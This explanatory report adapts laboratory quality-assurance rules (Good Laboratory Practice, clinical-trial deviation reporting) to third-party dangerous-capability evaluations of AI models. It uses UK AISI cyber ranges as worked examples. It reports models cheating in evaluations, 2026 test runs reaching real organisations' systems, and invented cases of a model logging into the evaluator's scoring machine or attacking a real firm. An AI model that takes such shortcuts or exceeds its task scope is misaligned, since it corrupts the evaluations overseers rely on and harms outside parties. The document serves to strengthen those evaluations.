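# Quality assurance standards for third-party dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models

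## What an outside evaluation involves and how it can go wrong

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Developers, the companies that build the models, run many of these tests themselves. They also give their models to third-party evaluators, which are outside companies, non-profits and government institutes that design or run their own tests. Laboratories that test the safety of drugs and pesticides have worked for decades under rules for planning, recording and independently checking their studies. AI evaluators have few comparable rules, and during 2026 several tests of hacking ability reached the computers of real organisations.

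### Who orders a test, and what depends on it

Hacking is only one of the capabilities at issue. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, also lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, deception, AI research and unconstrained autonomy.

The developer usually asks for the test, and has to supply the model either way. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on one such test, in which the security company worked with OpenAI to try a new model on three sets of hacking tasks. Governments also have their own evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that tests leading models before and after release.

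Companies and governments rely partly on these results when they decide whether and how to release a model, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*. OpenAI links results to release decisions through its Preparedness Framework, which sets capability thresholds. A model reaches the top cyber threshold, "Critical", if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets, end to end, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a Critical rating and released it in November 2026 with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help and a more permissive version for approved security users only, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

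A model that completes an attack in such a test can evidently do it, at least under those conditions, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, more time or other tools. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues therefore treat the worst behaviour a test finds as a lower bound on what the model could do, and hold that current tests cannot rule out a harmful capability.

### One evaluation from start to finish

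The simplest hacking test is a capture-the-flag task, a format that comes from human competitions. The evaluator hides a string of characters, the flag, in a system with a weakness, and the model has to exploit the weakness to retrieve the string. AISI has a suite of 95 narrow cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tasks test skills such as cryptography, web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Scoring is easy because the model either returns the right string or does not. The main drawback is limited realism. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute moved to larger environments because these tasks were not complex enough and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

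The larger environments are cyber ranges, which are whole simulated networks where an attack takes many linked steps. One AISI range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to takeover of a company network. AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI planted the attack route in that range but planted none in Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. Zero Energy tested whether models could find and exploit a way through a reasonably well-defended company network by themselves. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

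Building the environment took five months. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The environment simulated the network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. It had automated security controls, but no security team monitoring it, no cloud systems, no real users and no internet access.

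A language model by itself only produces text, so the evaluator connects it to its tools through agent software called a scaffold. The scaffold sends the model its instructions. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it on a machine inside the environment, and the model receives the output and writes the next command. This can continue for thousands of exchanges. For The Last Ones, the model had the tools of Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system that comes with hacking software, and could use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The scaffold also condensed the earlier part of the record when a run grew long.

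An evaluation score depends on the scaffold and token budget as well as the model. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was still improving on AISI's cyber ranges when the token budget ran out. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which covers safety benchmarks rather than hacking tests, found that vulnerability to scaffold effects differed by an order of magnitude between models.

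AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. The public version of a model refuses many hacking requests, and filters catch others, so a test of that version would not separate the model's ability from the strength of its safeguards. Evaluators want to measure ability separately because safeguards sometimes fail. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues cite a competition that produced over 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI systems already in use. Because the safeguards were off, AISI's result does not describe the public product, as AISI notes in the abstract of its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

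Disabling a model's safeguards also makes an evaluation riskier, because a safeguard that makes the model refuse to attack might have stopped it from attacking the wrong machine. Evaluators then have to rely more on containment, meaning the sandbox (the isolated computing environment), the network rules, the monitoring and the power to stop a run. Some evaluators loosen part of the containment too. AISI's *Incident Report*, on one of the 2026 cases, describes "deliberately permissive conditions" that included access to the open internet as well as disabled filters.

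A run is one attempt by a model at one task. Models take different routes on different attempts, so evaluators repeat the task. Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, so a single attempt would probably have been recorded as a failure. Before its release, GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 runs on Zero Energy between 10 and 13 November. The median successful run took 15.4 hours. Twelve runs of that length do not fit end to end into four days, so several must have happened at once, presumably through the night. Any requirement that a person watch every run would have to allow for simultaneous and overnight runs.

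Each run leaves a transcript of the instructions, the model's reasoning and actions, and the responses it received. These transcripts are the main evidence of what happened, and there can be many of them. When AISI checked five models for cheating on its cyber tasks, it had 475 runs for each model, or 2,375 in all.

Scoring the Zero Energy runs mostly meant counting successes. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, never solved it. Evaluators can also give partial credit. On The Last Ones, for example, Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Leaving out an interrupted run is reasonable when the cause had nothing to do with the model, and AISI disclosed the one it left out. But an evaluator who quietly dropped failed runs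 could turn a poor score into a perfect one. The widely quoted figures of 5 hours 18 minutes and $50 can also mislead, because they come from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, while its median run cost $168.

The last step is the report. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues ask that it document the system version, the environment, the task, the elicitation procedure (how the evaluator tried to get the model's best performance), the success criteria, and the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to a real risk. Irregular's report shows why these details matter. GPT-6 Astra managed to run its own code through a flaw in a common browser, but the test configuration had disabled the browser's content sandbox. Irregular notes that the same flaw would not by itself give an attacker full control of a browser with ordinary settings. Without that note, a reader would think the finding was much more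 serious than it is.

### Three faults

Tests like this can go wrong in many ways that no procedure can fix. For instance, models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently. Three other faults come from how evaluators set up, limit and record their work. The examples below are invented.

An environment fault occurs when the machines or networks are not set up as planned. For example, an evaluator plans a sandbox with no route to the internet, but an engineer copies the network rules from an older project, and one rule leaves a port open to the outside. If the model never tries the port, the transcripts will look normal, so even several uneventful runs are poor evidence that the environment is sound.

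An out-of-scope action is one that goes beyond the limits of the model's task. Suppose the environment matches the plan, and the instructions permit the model to attack three named servers. The model gets stuck on the second, finds a password for the evaluator's own scoring machine, logs in and copies the flag from there. A reviewer who reads that far in the transcript can see each of these steps.

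Models cheat fairly often in evaluations. AISI counts an action as cheating if it takes a shortcut to the goal and is either outside the task's scope or explicitly banned, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Rates ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, The Decoder reports. The limits of a task can also be vague. In one of the 2026 incidents, the instructions named three target environments and told the model to compromise them all. The security expert Bruce Schneier judged that the AI had gone beyond the assignment but "didn't actually break any explicit prohibitions", in Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). If the evaluator doesn't write the scope down, people will argue afterwards about whether the model went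 outside it.

An unrecorded deviation is a departure from the protocol, the approved written plan of the test, that nobody writes down. For example, a protocol might call for ten runs with equal token budgets and a person watching the live log. On the seventh night the watcher is ill. A run crashes, and a colleague restarts it with double the budget. The report then describes ten monitored runs under identical conditions. Nothing escaped, and the overall result may be right, but readers cannot tell whether it is. Such deviations are common in any long experiment and often justified. If the colleague had recorded what changed, when and why, the team could have excluded the run or reported it separately.

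A single fault can spoil the measurement and harm outsiders at the same time. In the open-port example, the invented target company might share its name with a real firm. If the model looks up the name, finds the real firm's website and spends six hours breaking into it, the firm suffers an intrusion and the evaluator loses a run, because those hours don't measure how the model performs on the simulated network. If the model finds something on the site that passes for the flag, the score will be wrong too. Checking the port once before the first run would prevent both the intrusion and the spoiled measurement.

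Zero Energy also had an environment fault. A misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They still had no login credentials, but AISI says they started roughly where an intruder with a foothold would. The internet was off, so this put no outsiders at risk, but it changed what the test measured. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers an end-to-end attack, and these runs provide less evidence about getting in from outside than AISI had planned. AISI still considers the results support for the Critical rating, which seems fair given how much of the attack remained to be done. It disclosed the error and will test outside and foothold starts separately in the next version.

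### Quality control and quality assurance

Two different kinds of checking, quality assurance and quality control, are relevant to these faults. *Quality Assurance vs Quality Control*, a guide from the American Society for Quality (ASQ), notes that many people use the terms interchangeably.

Quality control is checking the work itself. OECD's *Advisory Document of the Working Party on Good Laboratory Practice* (2022), which interprets the rules for laboratory safety studies, describes it as routine checking, measuring and testing to make sure data are accurate. In an AI evaluation, an engineer does quality control when she tries to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox before the first run, as does a colleague who rescores a sample of transcripts.

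Quality assurance is independent checking that the work follows its rules. The reviewer checks whether the protocol required a test of the port, whether a dated record shows that the engineer did it before the first run, and what she did if it failed, but does not repeat the test. The distinction between quality control and quality assurance is much the same in clinical trials. ACRP's *Quality Control (QC)* defines quality control as verifying that trial activities meet their quality requirements, while ACRP's *Quality Assurance (QA)* covers the systematic actions that keep a trial's conduct, records and reports in line with good clinical practice and regulation.

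ASQ treats quality control as a subset of quality assurance. The OECD separates the two more clearly, which suits evaluations better. Under its guidance, quality control is the responsibility of the study director, the one person responsible for the whole study. Quality assurance staff inspect everything, including the quality control, and report their findings to the study director and to management. They do not approve deviations and normally take no part in fixing problems, so that they never have to inspect their own decisions.

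An evaluation needs both kinds of checking. In the example of the restarted run, quality control could pass everything, since the flags and the arithmetic were correct. Somebody would find the doubled budget only by comparing the records with the protocol. Quality assurance can also miss problems, because it checks against rules that somebody has to write first. If the protocol does not mention outgoing connections, an inspector can certify full compliance even though the port is open.

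A third-party evaluator is independent of the developer, but its staff are not independent of their own test and have the usual reasons to think it went well. The OECD rules out any line of authority, in either direction, between an inspector and the person whose work is inspected. It allows small organisations to have one part-time staff member coordinate quality assurance and to hire inspectors from outside.

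## From 1976: laboratory fraud and the rules of Good Laboratory Practice

The OECD's insistence on independent inspectors goes back to a scandal in American safety testing. In April 1976 government inspectors spent six days at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) in Northbrook, Illinois, according to a U.S. Senate hearing record. Companies paid IBT, a contract research organisation, to test drugs, pesticides and other chemicals on animals, then sent its reports to regulators as evidence that the products were safe. *“Ashamed” to Put His Name to It* (Rosner and Markowitz, 2023) reports that IBT carried out about 22,000 toxicology studies, between 35 and 40 percent of all the tests done in private American laboratories. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and food additives in the United States, had become suspicious because the data in one IBT study were inconsistent.

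Wild rats got into IBT's animal rooms, chewed the feet of the caged rats and bred with escaped ones until technicians could not tell them apart. Staff replaced dead animals with live ones without recording it. For some periods nobody weighed the animals, and an assistant toxicologist, Philip Smith, testified that he watched his superior, Paul Wright, make up the missing weights "out of his head". Rosner and Markowitz have been expert witnesses in lawsuits against Monsanto, IBT's largest customer, but these details come from IBT's own staff.

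The customer could also influence a report's wording. In 1975 IBT sent Monsanto a draft report that called one of its chemicals "slightly tumorigenic". Monsanto's toxicology manager asked for "does not appear to be carcinogenic" instead, and IBT made the change.

*The Amicus Journal* (1983) reports that pathologists from the FDA, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Canada and Sweden began auditing IBT's studies in late 1979. The EPA accepted that over 80 percent of IBT's test results were invalid, according to *The History of the Chemical Industry and the EPA* by the Cornucopia Institute, a farming and food campaign group that is critical of the agency.

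The 1981 indictment, *United States of America vs. Joseph C. Calandra*, named Calandra, IBT's former president, and three colleagues. The charges centred on a study of an antibacterial agent used in soap. The report described a 24-month study, although many of the animals had been in it for much less time, and it understated how many had died. In October 1983 a Chicago court convicted the three colleagues, including Wright, but not Calandra, of mail fraud. It also convicted two of them of making false statements to the government. The Christian Science Monitor's *3 former officials found guilty in lab fraud case* reports that later tests by other laboratories had shown the products to be safe. If so, some of the faked studies had correct conclusions, but a regulator who had only IBT's reports could not have known that.

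The FDA had also found serious faults at the drug company G.D. Searle, which did much of its testing in its own laboratories. That investigation ended without criminal charges. A wider FDA survey then found similar problems elsewhere, according to *USA Population Safety at Risk*, a Research Quality Association training course.

### Two sets of rules

The FDA published its rules of Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) in December 1978, and they took effect in June 1979. They form Part 58 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR Part 58). They cover nonclinical laboratory studies, meaning experiments that test a product's safety on animals, plants, microorganisms or parts of them, in support of an application to the FDA. The rules exclude studies on people and early exploratory work to see whether a substance has any use. The FDA revised the rules in 1987, after evaluating them alongside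 data from its inspection programme.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly industrialised countries, adopted its own Principles of GLP in 1981 and revised them in 1997. It did so partly to help trade, since a company would have to repeat the same animal study for each market if every country insisted on its own tests. Under the *Decision concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data in the Assessment of Chemicals* (1981), participating countries accept each other's test data if the laboratory followed both the OECD's guidelines for that kind of test and the GLP Principles.

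The two sets of rules are similar enough that one study can illustrate both. Suppose a laboratory will feed a new drug to rats for two years.

### The study director and the protocol

Before the study starts, the laboratory's management must name a study director, a scientist or other professional with suitable training. The Food and Drug Administration's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1987) gives the director overall responsibility for the technical conduct of the study and for interpreting, analysing, documenting and reporting the results. The director must ensure that staff follow the approved protocol and record the data accurately, including unexpected reactions. If something unforeseen could affect the study, the director must ensure that someone records it when it happens and that the laboratory takes and documents corrective action.

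The OECD's *Council Decision Amending Annex II to the Council Decision* (1998), which contains the revised Principles, adds some duties. The study director must assess how any deviation affected the study and make sure the laboratory has validated the computer systems it uses. She signs the final report to accept responsibility for the validity of the data and to state how far the study complied with GLP. Her signature does not determine legal liability, which depends on national law. Management is responsible for providing enough staff and equipment.

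A study can have only one study director at a time. The OECD's *The Role and Responsibilities of the Study Director in GLP Studies* (1999) explains that without a single person in charge, staff may receive conflicting instructions and carry out the plan badly. The study director can delegate tasks, for instance to a principal investigator at a second site, but not the final responsibility. Having one name on the report also makes it harder for people to blame each other afterwards, though the OECD does not give this as a reason.

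The OECD acknowledges that, in theory, the study director could only fulfil this responsibility by being present all the time, but people take holidays and fall ill. If she can still be reached, a short absence may need no replacement. If a critical phase falls within it, the laboratory can move that phase, or management can appoint a replacement or delegate her responsibilities for it. When she returns, she has to find out whether anyone departed from GLP in her absence and document any departures.

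The protocol must state the study's objectives and all its methods, including the rats' strain, number, sex, age and weight range, the doses, the measurements, the statistical methods and the ways of controlling bias. It must also set limits for feed contaminants that could interfere with the results. The study officially begins on the day the study director signs the protocol. American rules also require the date of the sponsor's approval, while the OECD requires that approval only where national law does.

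Writing all this down in advance limits what the laboratory can do once it has seen the results. If tumours are slightly more common in the treated rats, nobody can quietly switch to a statistical test under which the difference is no longer significant. The study director can still amend the protocol, but she has to give a reason, sign the change and date it. The laboratory must record unplanned departures from the protocol separately, and contract laboratories later built much of their quality work around those records.

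### The substance, the procedures and the raw data

The laboratory has to know what it is giving the animals, so someone must determine and document the identity, strength, purity and composition of each batch of the drug. They must also check that it stays stable, since a drug that breaks down in storage may look safer than it is. The containers carry the batch number and any expiry date. For studies longer than four weeks, American rules require the laboratory to keep a reserve sample of each batch, so that a later investigator can analyse what the animals received.

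The sponsor often supplies the substance being tested, as an AI developer supplies the model. The OECD therefore requires the sponsor and the laboratory to work out a way to verify the substance's identity. A laboratory that copied the name from the sponsor's label would be relying on the company whose product it was testing.

Standard operating procedures are written instructions for work that recurs from study to study, such as caring for animals, calibrating equipment and handling data. The American rules require a procedure for dealing with animals found dead or dying. IBT's staff had dealt with them by putting new rats in the cages. Management approves the procedures and keeps every old version with its date, so that someone reading the records years later can see which instructions applied on a given day. Staff must document any departure from a procedure during a study, and in the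 United States the study director must authorise it.

Raw data are the original records of what people observed and did, or exact copies of them. The American definition covers whatever a reader needs to reconstruct and evaluate the report. Staff must record observations directly, promptly and legibly, in ink if writing by hand, and date and sign or initial each entry. Anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original readable, give a reason, and sign and date the change. For example, a technician who writes 412 grams and then notices that the rat weighed 421 must add the correct weight and leave the 412 readable.

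These rules would have made IBT's body weights much harder to fake. Wright only had to fill gaps in a report. Under GLP he would have needed a dated and initialled entry for every number, and the entries would have had to agree with other records. Determined people can still forge a whole set of records. In March 1991, nearly twelve years after the American rules took effect, the EPA announced an investigation of Craven Laboratories in Texas for allegedly falsifying data that chemical companies had used to get pesticides approved.

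### The quality assurance unit and its inspections

The American regulation calls the independent inspectors the quality assurance unit and requires them to be entirely separate from the people who direct and conduct the study. The unit keeps copies of the protocols and a master schedule of every study in the laboratory, with its sponsor, study director, starting date and current status. The schedule makes it harder for a laboratory to hide a study with unwelcome results.

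The unit has to inspect each study often enough to assure its integrity. Inspectors sign a record of what they looked at, what they found and what they recommended. They must immediately report any problem likely to affect the study's integrity to the study director and management.

FDA inspectors can see the dates and subjects of these internal inspections, but their normal right to read and copy records does not extend to the findings. The regulation gives no reason for the exemption, but presumably staff would write less frankly if every criticism went straight to the regulator. The drawback is that an outsider can confirm that a study was inspected without learning what was wrong with it.

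The OECD Principles divide inspections into three kinds:

- A study-based inspection follows one particular study. An inspector might watch the staff give the rats their first dose and compare what they do with the protocol.
- A facility-based inspection covers what many studies share, such as the premises, staff training, equipment maintenance, computer systems and archive. The results go to management, and the laboratory informs every study director, because a faulty freezer could have spoiled samples from several studies.
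- A process-based inspection covers an activity that staff repeat very often in much the same way, such as preparing samples. The inspector watches it periodically, independently of any particular study.

Process-based inspection saves a great deal of work in a laboratory that repeats the same procedure hundreds of times. The OECD accepts that it also means inspectors may never see some studies during the experimental work. Some national authorities find this too lax and require inspectors to check part of the experimental work in every study. The main difficulty is making sure that inspectors see what normally happens, because a technician may be less careful when no inspector is there, and an inexperienced technician may do the same job differently.

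The OECD wants inspectors to look at the "critical phases" of every study, meaning the activities on which its quality and validity depend. New or infrequent activities, even fairly simple ones, also need inspection in every study until they have become routine and the laboratory is confident in how staff perform them. The inspectors choose the phases, but they are supposed to consult the study director or another expert who understands the method. Inspectors should normally attend in person, and the OECD allows video calls as a substitute only in exceptional situations.

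For the rest, a laboratory can set the frequency of inspections by risk, considering how likely a fault is, whether anyone would notice it, and what damage it would do. For example, if staff label sample tubes by hand, a validated automatic barcode reader would make mix-ups rarer, so inspectors could spend less time on the labels. The laboratory has to document this reasoning and revisit it when staff, equipment or the workload changes.

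### The report, the archive and the regulator

When the study ends, the study director writes or assembles the final report, which describes the methods, the substance, the animals, the calculations and the conclusions. American rules also require it to describe all circumstances that may have affected the quality or integrity of the data. The study director signs and dates the report. Later corrections require a signed amendment that identifies the changed part and gives the reason for the change.

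Before that, the quality assurance unit compares the report with the raw data and the methods. A unit checking IBT's reports would have looked for the weighing records and found gaps. The unit then signs a quality assurance statement, which is included in the report. Under the OECD Principles, the statement lists the types and dates of the inspections, the phases inspected, and the dates when inspectors reported to management and the study director. It also confirms that the report reflects the raw data. The OECD warns that regulators may reject a study if the statement is incomplete, and recommends that the unit sign only if the evidence supports the study director's claim to have followed GLP.

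The protocol, raw data, samples and report then go into an archive with restricted access and a named person in charge. American rules vary the retention period with what happened to the study. For an ordinary marketing application, the laboratory can generally discard the records two years after approval or five years after submission, whichever period is shorter. If the laboratory closes, the archive passes to the sponsor. This preserves the records but gives them to the party with the strongest interest in the result.

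The FDA can inspect the laboratory and will not consider a study in support of an application if the laboratory refuses an inspection. It can also disqualify a laboratory, but only if it finds that the laboratory broke the rules, that this harmed the validity of its studies, and that milder measures have not worked or probably would not. The agency may then presume that the laboratory's other studies, including earlier ones, are also unacceptable. A company cannot use these rules to hide a bad result, because rejection of a study does not cancel any legal duty to submit its findings.

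### Short studies and computer systems

A full protocol and report for every study would be excessive for a laboratory that runs the same three-day test every week. The OECD defines a short-term study as one of short duration that relies on widely used, routine techniques, so a quick experiment with a new method does not qualify. For short-term studies, the laboratory can write one general plan and add a short supplement for each study, with details such as the substance, the dates and the name of the study director. The final report can have the same structure, and the laboratory does not have to keep a reserve sample.

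Quality assurance staff can then check the general plan and the general report periodically, as long as they check every supplement. This focuses their effort on the parts that change. But a mistake in the general plan will affect every study that uses it until somebody notices.

Computers needed further rules because a file, unlike a paper record, can be changed without leaving a visible trace. The OECD's *Application of GLP Principles to Computerised Systems* (2016) defines validation as demonstrating that a system is suitable for its intended purpose throughout its life. The laboratory first writes down what the system has to do. It assesses what could go wrong, sets acceptance criteria, and tests the system against them under a plan made in advance. Where possible, it runs these tests in a separate environment equivalent to the real one. It keeps the results and formally accepts the system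 before anyone uses it in a study.

How much testing is needed depends on the system. An electronic balance or a freezer may need only a simpler check, called qualification, because many other laboratories already use the same product. Software written for one laboratory has the highest inherent risk because no other laboratory has experience with it. The OECD allows retrospective validation only in a few cases, for instance when a laboratory starts using an existing system for unforeseen GLP work.

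A system may change after it passes its tests, so the laboratory has to control changes to both hardware and software, including automatic security patches, and know the configuration at any time. It must be able to trace each study result to the validated configuration that produced it. After a repair or modification, someone has to verify and document that the system is still valid.

The system also needs an audit trail, a record of who changed which data and when. People involved in a study must not be able to change the audit trail's settings, and an analyst should not have administrator rights over the system that holds her results. Staff must record any problem with the system. If a problem requires repair, the laboratory must identify its root cause and be able to trace which studies it affected.

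A laboratory that buys software or cloud services needs a written agreement setting out who is responsible for what. The supplier does not have to follow GLP, but it needs a documented quality system that the laboratory's management has found acceptable. The laboratory must still run its own acceptance tests on the systems it buys. Laboratories can also outsource their IT security, but the OECD leaves them responsible for it.

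These rules mainly protect the data. For example, a laboratory must identify the functions of a purchased system that it does not intend to use, but it need not test them. This is reasonable for a spare feature in a statistics program, but much less so for an unused network connection in a hacking test.

### The dispute over validity

People disagree about whether GLP makes a study's results valid or only traceable, and the official texts do little to resolve this. The current American regulation, according to the eCFR, is meant to assure the "quality and integrity" of safety data. The OECD Principles define GLP as a quality system for the organisation and conditions of studies, which suggests that it is mainly administrative. But the OECD's summary of the Principles gives their aim as "quality and validity", and the study director has to accept responsibility for the validity of the data.

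The quality assurance unit does not have to check whether the study could have detected the harm. A laboratory could choose a strain of rat that happens to be insensitive to the drug, document everything perfectly and pass every inspection.

John Peterson Myers and colleagues made a similar objection in 2009, in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices as a Criterion for Selecting Data*. The FDA and the European Food Safety Authority had given special weight to two industry-funded GLP studies of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, and much less weight to many publicly funded studies done outside GLP. Myers and colleagues argued that the two GLP studies had seriously flawed methods. In their view, a finding is reliable if other scientists have independently replicated it with suitable and sensitive methods, and GLP requires neither independent replication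 nor the use of such methods.

Rochelle Tyl, study director of the criticised work, replied the same year in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation and Risk Assessment*. She defended her studies as following official test guidelines, and complained that her critics had not discussed the different roles of guideline studies and exploratory research. Small exploratory studies can find an early effect, but she wanted validated measurements and larger, longer studies to establish whether it led to harm. Richard Becker and colleagues also published a letter defending GLP.

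Myers and colleagues are right that compliance with GLP does not make a result valid, but Tyl's distinction helps explain why regulators still value it. The OECD's rule on mutual acceptance requires a laboratory to follow both the test guidelines and GLP. The method is supposed to come from the guidelines, and GLP provides evidence that the laboratory followed it. If the method is poor, a perfect GLP record shows only that the laboratory did what it had planned. But a sceptic can use that record to find out exactly what the laboratory did, which is often impossible from a published paper alone.

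## From the 1980s to 2025: deviation reports and audits in contract research

After the IBT scandal, companies continued to hire outside laboratories, and they also hired contractors to help run clinical trials. A company that outsources this work sees little of it, so it has to settle who does what, find out about mistakes, and check that the contractor has reported all of them. The most detailed rules for this come from clinical trials, where a mistake can injure people as well as spoil the data.

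### What a sponsor can hand over

eCFR's *Part 312—Investigational New Drug Application* (1987) distinguishes three parties in American trials of new drugs. The sponsor starts the trial and takes responsibility for it. The investigator, usually a doctor, conducts the trial and directs how participants receive the drug. A contract research organisation (CRO) is an independent contractor that takes over at least one of the sponsor's obligations, such as designing the protocol, monitoring the trial or evaluating reports.

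Section 312.52 lets the sponsor transfer any or all of its obligations to a CRO, but only in writing. If the sponsor transfers only some of them, the document must describe each one, and any obligation it leaves out stays with the sponsor. If the sponsor transfers all of them, one general statement is enough. A CRO that fails to meet an obligation it has taken on faces the same regulatory action as a sponsor would.

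For example, a contract might say that the CRO will visit the hospitals and check their records, but not who will tell the FDA about new side effects. The sponsor then has to do it, even if everyone had assumed that the CRO would. The rule assigns every duty, but a sponsor may not know which ones it still has. An FDA official, Ann Meeker O'Connell, traced some sponsors' problems to "a lack of clarity in the transfer of obligations", according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Sponsors and CROs both have key role in quality; FDA* (2011). Other problems arose when sponsors did little to oversee the work while it was going on.

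The sponsor's obligations include choosing qualified investigators, monitoring the trial, making sure it follows the protocol, and promptly telling the FDA and the investigators about significant new risks. A sponsor that discovers an investigator breaking the rules must either get the investigator to comply or stop sending them the drug and end their part in the trial. If the sponsor decides that the drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk, it must stop the affected trials within five working days. The investigator's duties, such as protecting the people in their care, are separate from the sponsor's, so the sponsor cannot transfer them to a CRO.

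On paper, then, an American sponsor could transfer everything. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which drug regulators and industry agree on common standards, is stricter. Its *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), known as E6(R3), lets a sponsor transfer tasks but not the ultimate responsibility for them.

### One study at several sites

Laboratory studies can also involve several organisations. Suppose a British laboratory gives a drug to rats and sends their blood to a German laboratory for analysis. The OECD (2002) treats this as a single study with one protocol, one study director and one final report. The German staff need to know from the start that their work is part of a study controlled by the study director in Britain.

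The study director cannot be in both places, so the German laboratory's management appoints a principal investigator. He acts on her behalf for the blood analysis and is responsible for making sure it follows GLP. She still has to approve the protocol, its amendments and the final report herself. If she can control the German work adequately from Britain, the study does not need a principal investigator.

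The principal investigator agrees in writing to follow the protocol and GLP, for instance by signing the protocol. When his phase is finished, he gives the study director a written assurance that it complied with GLP, and she can rely partly on this when she signs her own statement. If he leaves partway through, his replacement has to assess whether the work done so far was compliant, so that someone can vouch for it.

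Most of the OECD's other advice is about communication. The study director should communicate directly with each principal investigator unless, for example, they need an interpreter. She should check in advance that they can reach each other, by sending trial messages and considering the phone signal at rural field stations. Commercial and confidentiality agreements should not stop the laboratories from exchanging information needed for the study.

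The British laboratory's management also names a lead quality assurance unit, which coordinates inspections with the German unit. Sometimes the sponsor does part of the work itself, such as analysing the samples, in which case its staff come under the study director's control for that phase and the lead unit may inspect them. This is an unusual position for a paying customer, and enforcing it probably takes some courage.

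### Amendments and deviations

The OECD defines an amendment as an intended change to the protocol after the study has begun, and a deviation as an unintended departure from the protocol. The laboratory keeps signed amendments with the protocol. Deviations must be promptly described, explained, acknowledged and dated, and the laboratory keeps these records with the raw data. A principal investigator can acknowledge deviations at their own site but cannot approve amendments.

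Stopping a study early also requires an amendment explaining why, according to the OECD's FAQ. This makes it harder to quietly abandon a study whose results look bad.

The OECD definitions do not cover a deliberate change that nobody approved. In the earlier example of an AI evaluation, a colleague restarted a crashed run with double the token budget and did not record the change. He meant to change the budget, so this was not an unintended departure, but it was not an approved amendment either.

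ICH closed this gap for clinical trials. Its guidance on trial reports, E3(R1), defines a deviation as "any change, divergence, or departure from the study design or procedures" in the protocol, intended or not. RAPS (2025), the website of a society for regulatory professionals, dates this definition to July 2012. The FDA's regulations did not define the term, and the agency proposed adopting the ICH definition in a draft guidance, *Protocol Deviations for Clinical Investigations of Drugs, Biological Products, and Devices* (December 2024).

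Under the draft, whether a change to a trial is an amendment or a deviation depends on when it is made. An institutional review board, the ethics committee that oversees a trial, normally has to approve a change before it takes effect. A change made before approval is a deviation, even if the investigator had to act at once to protect a participant. Acting in that case is right and legal, but the investigator still has to report it. This is sensible because staff are more likely to report a deviation if the word does not imply wrongdoing.

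The OECD and the FDA differ on how much the term "deviation" should cover. The OECD's *Position Paper on Quality Improvement Tools and GLP* (2022) includes departures from standard operating procedures and from GLP itself. The FDA wants to keep the term for departures from the protocol and its related plans. For example, if a staff member's signature is missing from a hospital's list of who does what, someone should fix it, but the FDA would not normally call it a deviation. The agency is concerned that such cases inflate the number of reports that sponsors, ethics committees and regulators have to read.

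### Which deviations are important

A visit that happens a day late and a dose of the wrong drug are both deviations, but ICH defines a deviation as important only if it might significantly affect the completeness, accuracy or reliability of the data, or a participant's rights, safety or well-being. Under E6(R3), which has nearly the same definition, the sponsor should set criteria for important deviations in each trial.

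The two parts of the definition often apply to different events. A hospital that fails to protect a participant's private health information may still have accurate data. Revealing too early which treatment a participant is getting may not endanger the participant, but it may change how doctors and patients judge the treatment's effects. Giving the wrong dose can harm both the participant and the data. The FDA considers all three deviations important. A consent form missing a participant's initials on one page would usually not be considered important.

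GLP has no equivalent of the second part, since the study director only has to assess how a deviation affected the study. Even the ICH definition covers only participants. Separately, American investigators must report unanticipated problems "involving risk to human subjects or others" to the ethics committee, so somebody outside the trial team would at least learn of a danger to a bystander.

The FDA also recommends replacing "major", "critical" and "significant" with "important". Shah writes in *Protocol Deviations* (2026) that there had historically been little regulatory clarity about how to classify and manage deviations. The FDA still listed the guidance as a draft in August 2026, and even the final version would not be legally binding.

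### From a missed blood test to a changed procedure

Suppose a new drug might damage the liver, and the protocol requires a blood test after four weeks. One hospital forgets to test one of its participants.

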